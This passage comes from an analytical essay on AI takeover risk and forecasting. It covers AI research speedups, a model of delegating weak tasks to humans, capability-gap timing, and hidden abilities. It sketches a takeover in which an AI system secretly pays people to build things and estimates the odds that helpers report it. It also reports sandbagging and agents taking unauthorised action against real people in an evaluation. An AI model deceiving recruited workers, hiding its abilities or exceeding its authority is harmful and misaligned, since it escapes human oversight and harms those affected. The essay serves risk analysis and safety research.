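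METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a similar number for a different quantity. In a small pilot, people spent eight hours making a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two AI models on one easily scored task, so it doesn't show how much AI speeds up research as a whole.

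The difference could be large. Redwood Research estimated that making engineers ten times as productive might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, since engineering is just one part of the research. With that speedup (k = 1.7), the wait in the example would be 7.6 years.

None of this refutes Benson-Tilsen, who set aside how fast companies do their current work. Faster benchmark progress would count against his view only if it also led to the ideas he considers missing. But Demski's argument doesn't require AI to produce those ideas, because human researchers would have more time to look for them if AI did the routine work.

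### Working around a weakness

A system may not have to close a gap if it can get someone or something else to do the work. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, gives a simple model of this for ordinary business. A job is a chain of n tasks, all of which must succeed. If q is the chance of success on each task, for a human (H) or an AI system (A), and every task goes to whichever is better at it, then

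chance of success = max(q₁ᴴ, q₁ᴬ) × … × max(qₙᴴ, qₙᴬ)

Suppose an AI system succeeds 99% of the time on each of nine tasks and 20% of the time on a tenth. Working alone, it completes the whole chain of ten 18% of the time. If a person who succeeds 95% of the time does the tenth task instead, the figure rises to 87%, even though the AI system has not improved at that task.

The same approach might work in a takeover. A system with money could pay people to build things without telling them what the work is for. If human workers did the physical production, the average wait in the arithmetic above would fall from 10.9 years to 4.2, the time needed to close the other four gaps. Coey also expects businesses to redesign jobs so that AI needs only its strong abilities, and a system could likewise choose a takeover plan that relies only on what it does well. A list of all the abilities a takeover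 might need can therefore make people look safer than they are, because no single plan needs every ability on the list.

Human helpers add risk because any of them might become suspicious. If a plan involved 50 people, each with an independent 2% chance of noticing and reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 64%. Using people to make up for weak physical skills therefore requires more skill at managing them, which is one of the least measured abilities on the list.

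People might also hand over control without a conflict. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes the possibility that people deliberately release highly independent systems or gradually lose their influence over institutions. Either way, a system could gain a lot of power without being good at planning against opponents.

### The order in which gaps close

Some arguments for a likely takeover go almost directly from today's systems to one that is far better than people at everything. These arguments become more complicated if the gaps close years apart, because AI systems might spend several years at about the human level in programming, AI research and computer security before anything far more capable exists. During those years, the danger would become much more obvious, and researchers could study when such systems turn against their users, use them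 for safety research, and have them guard more powerful systems.

Past progress in games is consistent with such a period. Go programs took about eight years to get from competent play to far beyond any human, and chess programs took about 40. Some AI safety researchers think that even three years with roughly human-level systems would make a takeover much less likely. Others reply that people will still face a first critical test, because they can't learn from a system too weak to take over how a stronger one will behave once it can. Both can be right, since the extra years would give people better tools and more evidence, but the lessons might not carry over to stronger systems.

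How long this period lasts depends on which gaps close first. In the five-gap example, the last gap closes an average of 7.9/k years after the research gaps do. That is almost eight years if AI doesn't speed up the work, four if it doubles the pace and 1.6 if it makes it five times as fast. Demski's order of closures therefore shortens both the total wait and the time to prepare.

Cotra feared that companies would use AI mainly to speed up AI research and put little effort into products. Most people would then see only modest assistants until very late, which could hide the danger from them. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he expected systems to need real use to learn. But he said he would change his mind substantially if internal company records showed AI systems rapidly gaining authority over teams, purchases and large sums of money. Both wanted companies to disclose more about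 their internal use of AI.

### Abilities that tests have missed

A missing test can hide a strength as well as a weakness, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that an existing test can hide a strength too. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens (short pieces of text) a model may process on a task. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best models completed 80% of the time rose from about two hours to 14 hours. In one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens.

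The same models were tested at both limits, so the low score came from the test. The lower limit also made progress look slower, since the trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The effect is smaller where a model can't check its own work. On a set of healthcare questions, for example, extra computing stopped helping within the usual budget.

Some abilities are hard to test safely. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute stopped its highest-risk cybersecurity tests while it improved security, and by October it could resume most of its evaluation work (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026), but models had kept improving during the pause.

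A model might also hide what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models in experiments have done worse on evaluations than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that some models could sandbag when told to. It searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs that models had planned to underperform without being told to, and found none, though its method could have missed some.

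Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight relevant abilities and tendencies in systems available up to mid-2025. They judged the evidence for most of these abilities and tendencies weak, usually because the tests were artificial and not because models had clearly failed. The two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. It may never be possible to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, because a responsible test would have to remove the conditions that make it realistic. The review may still overstate the danger, because the selection partly favoured influential studies, and striking positive results attract more attention.

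The Singapore consensus concludes that current systems can't yet cause a loss of control. That is a reasonable reading of tests on separate abilities, but it is less reassuring about abilities nobody has tested. Narayanan advised assuming that every model can escape and copy itself, and building defences that don't depend on this being difficult.

When a model fails a test for an ability, the result is more reassuring if the test was likely to find that ability. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and a test would reveal the ability half the time if the model had it. If the model fails the test, the chance falls to 25%. If nobody runs the test, it stays at 40%.
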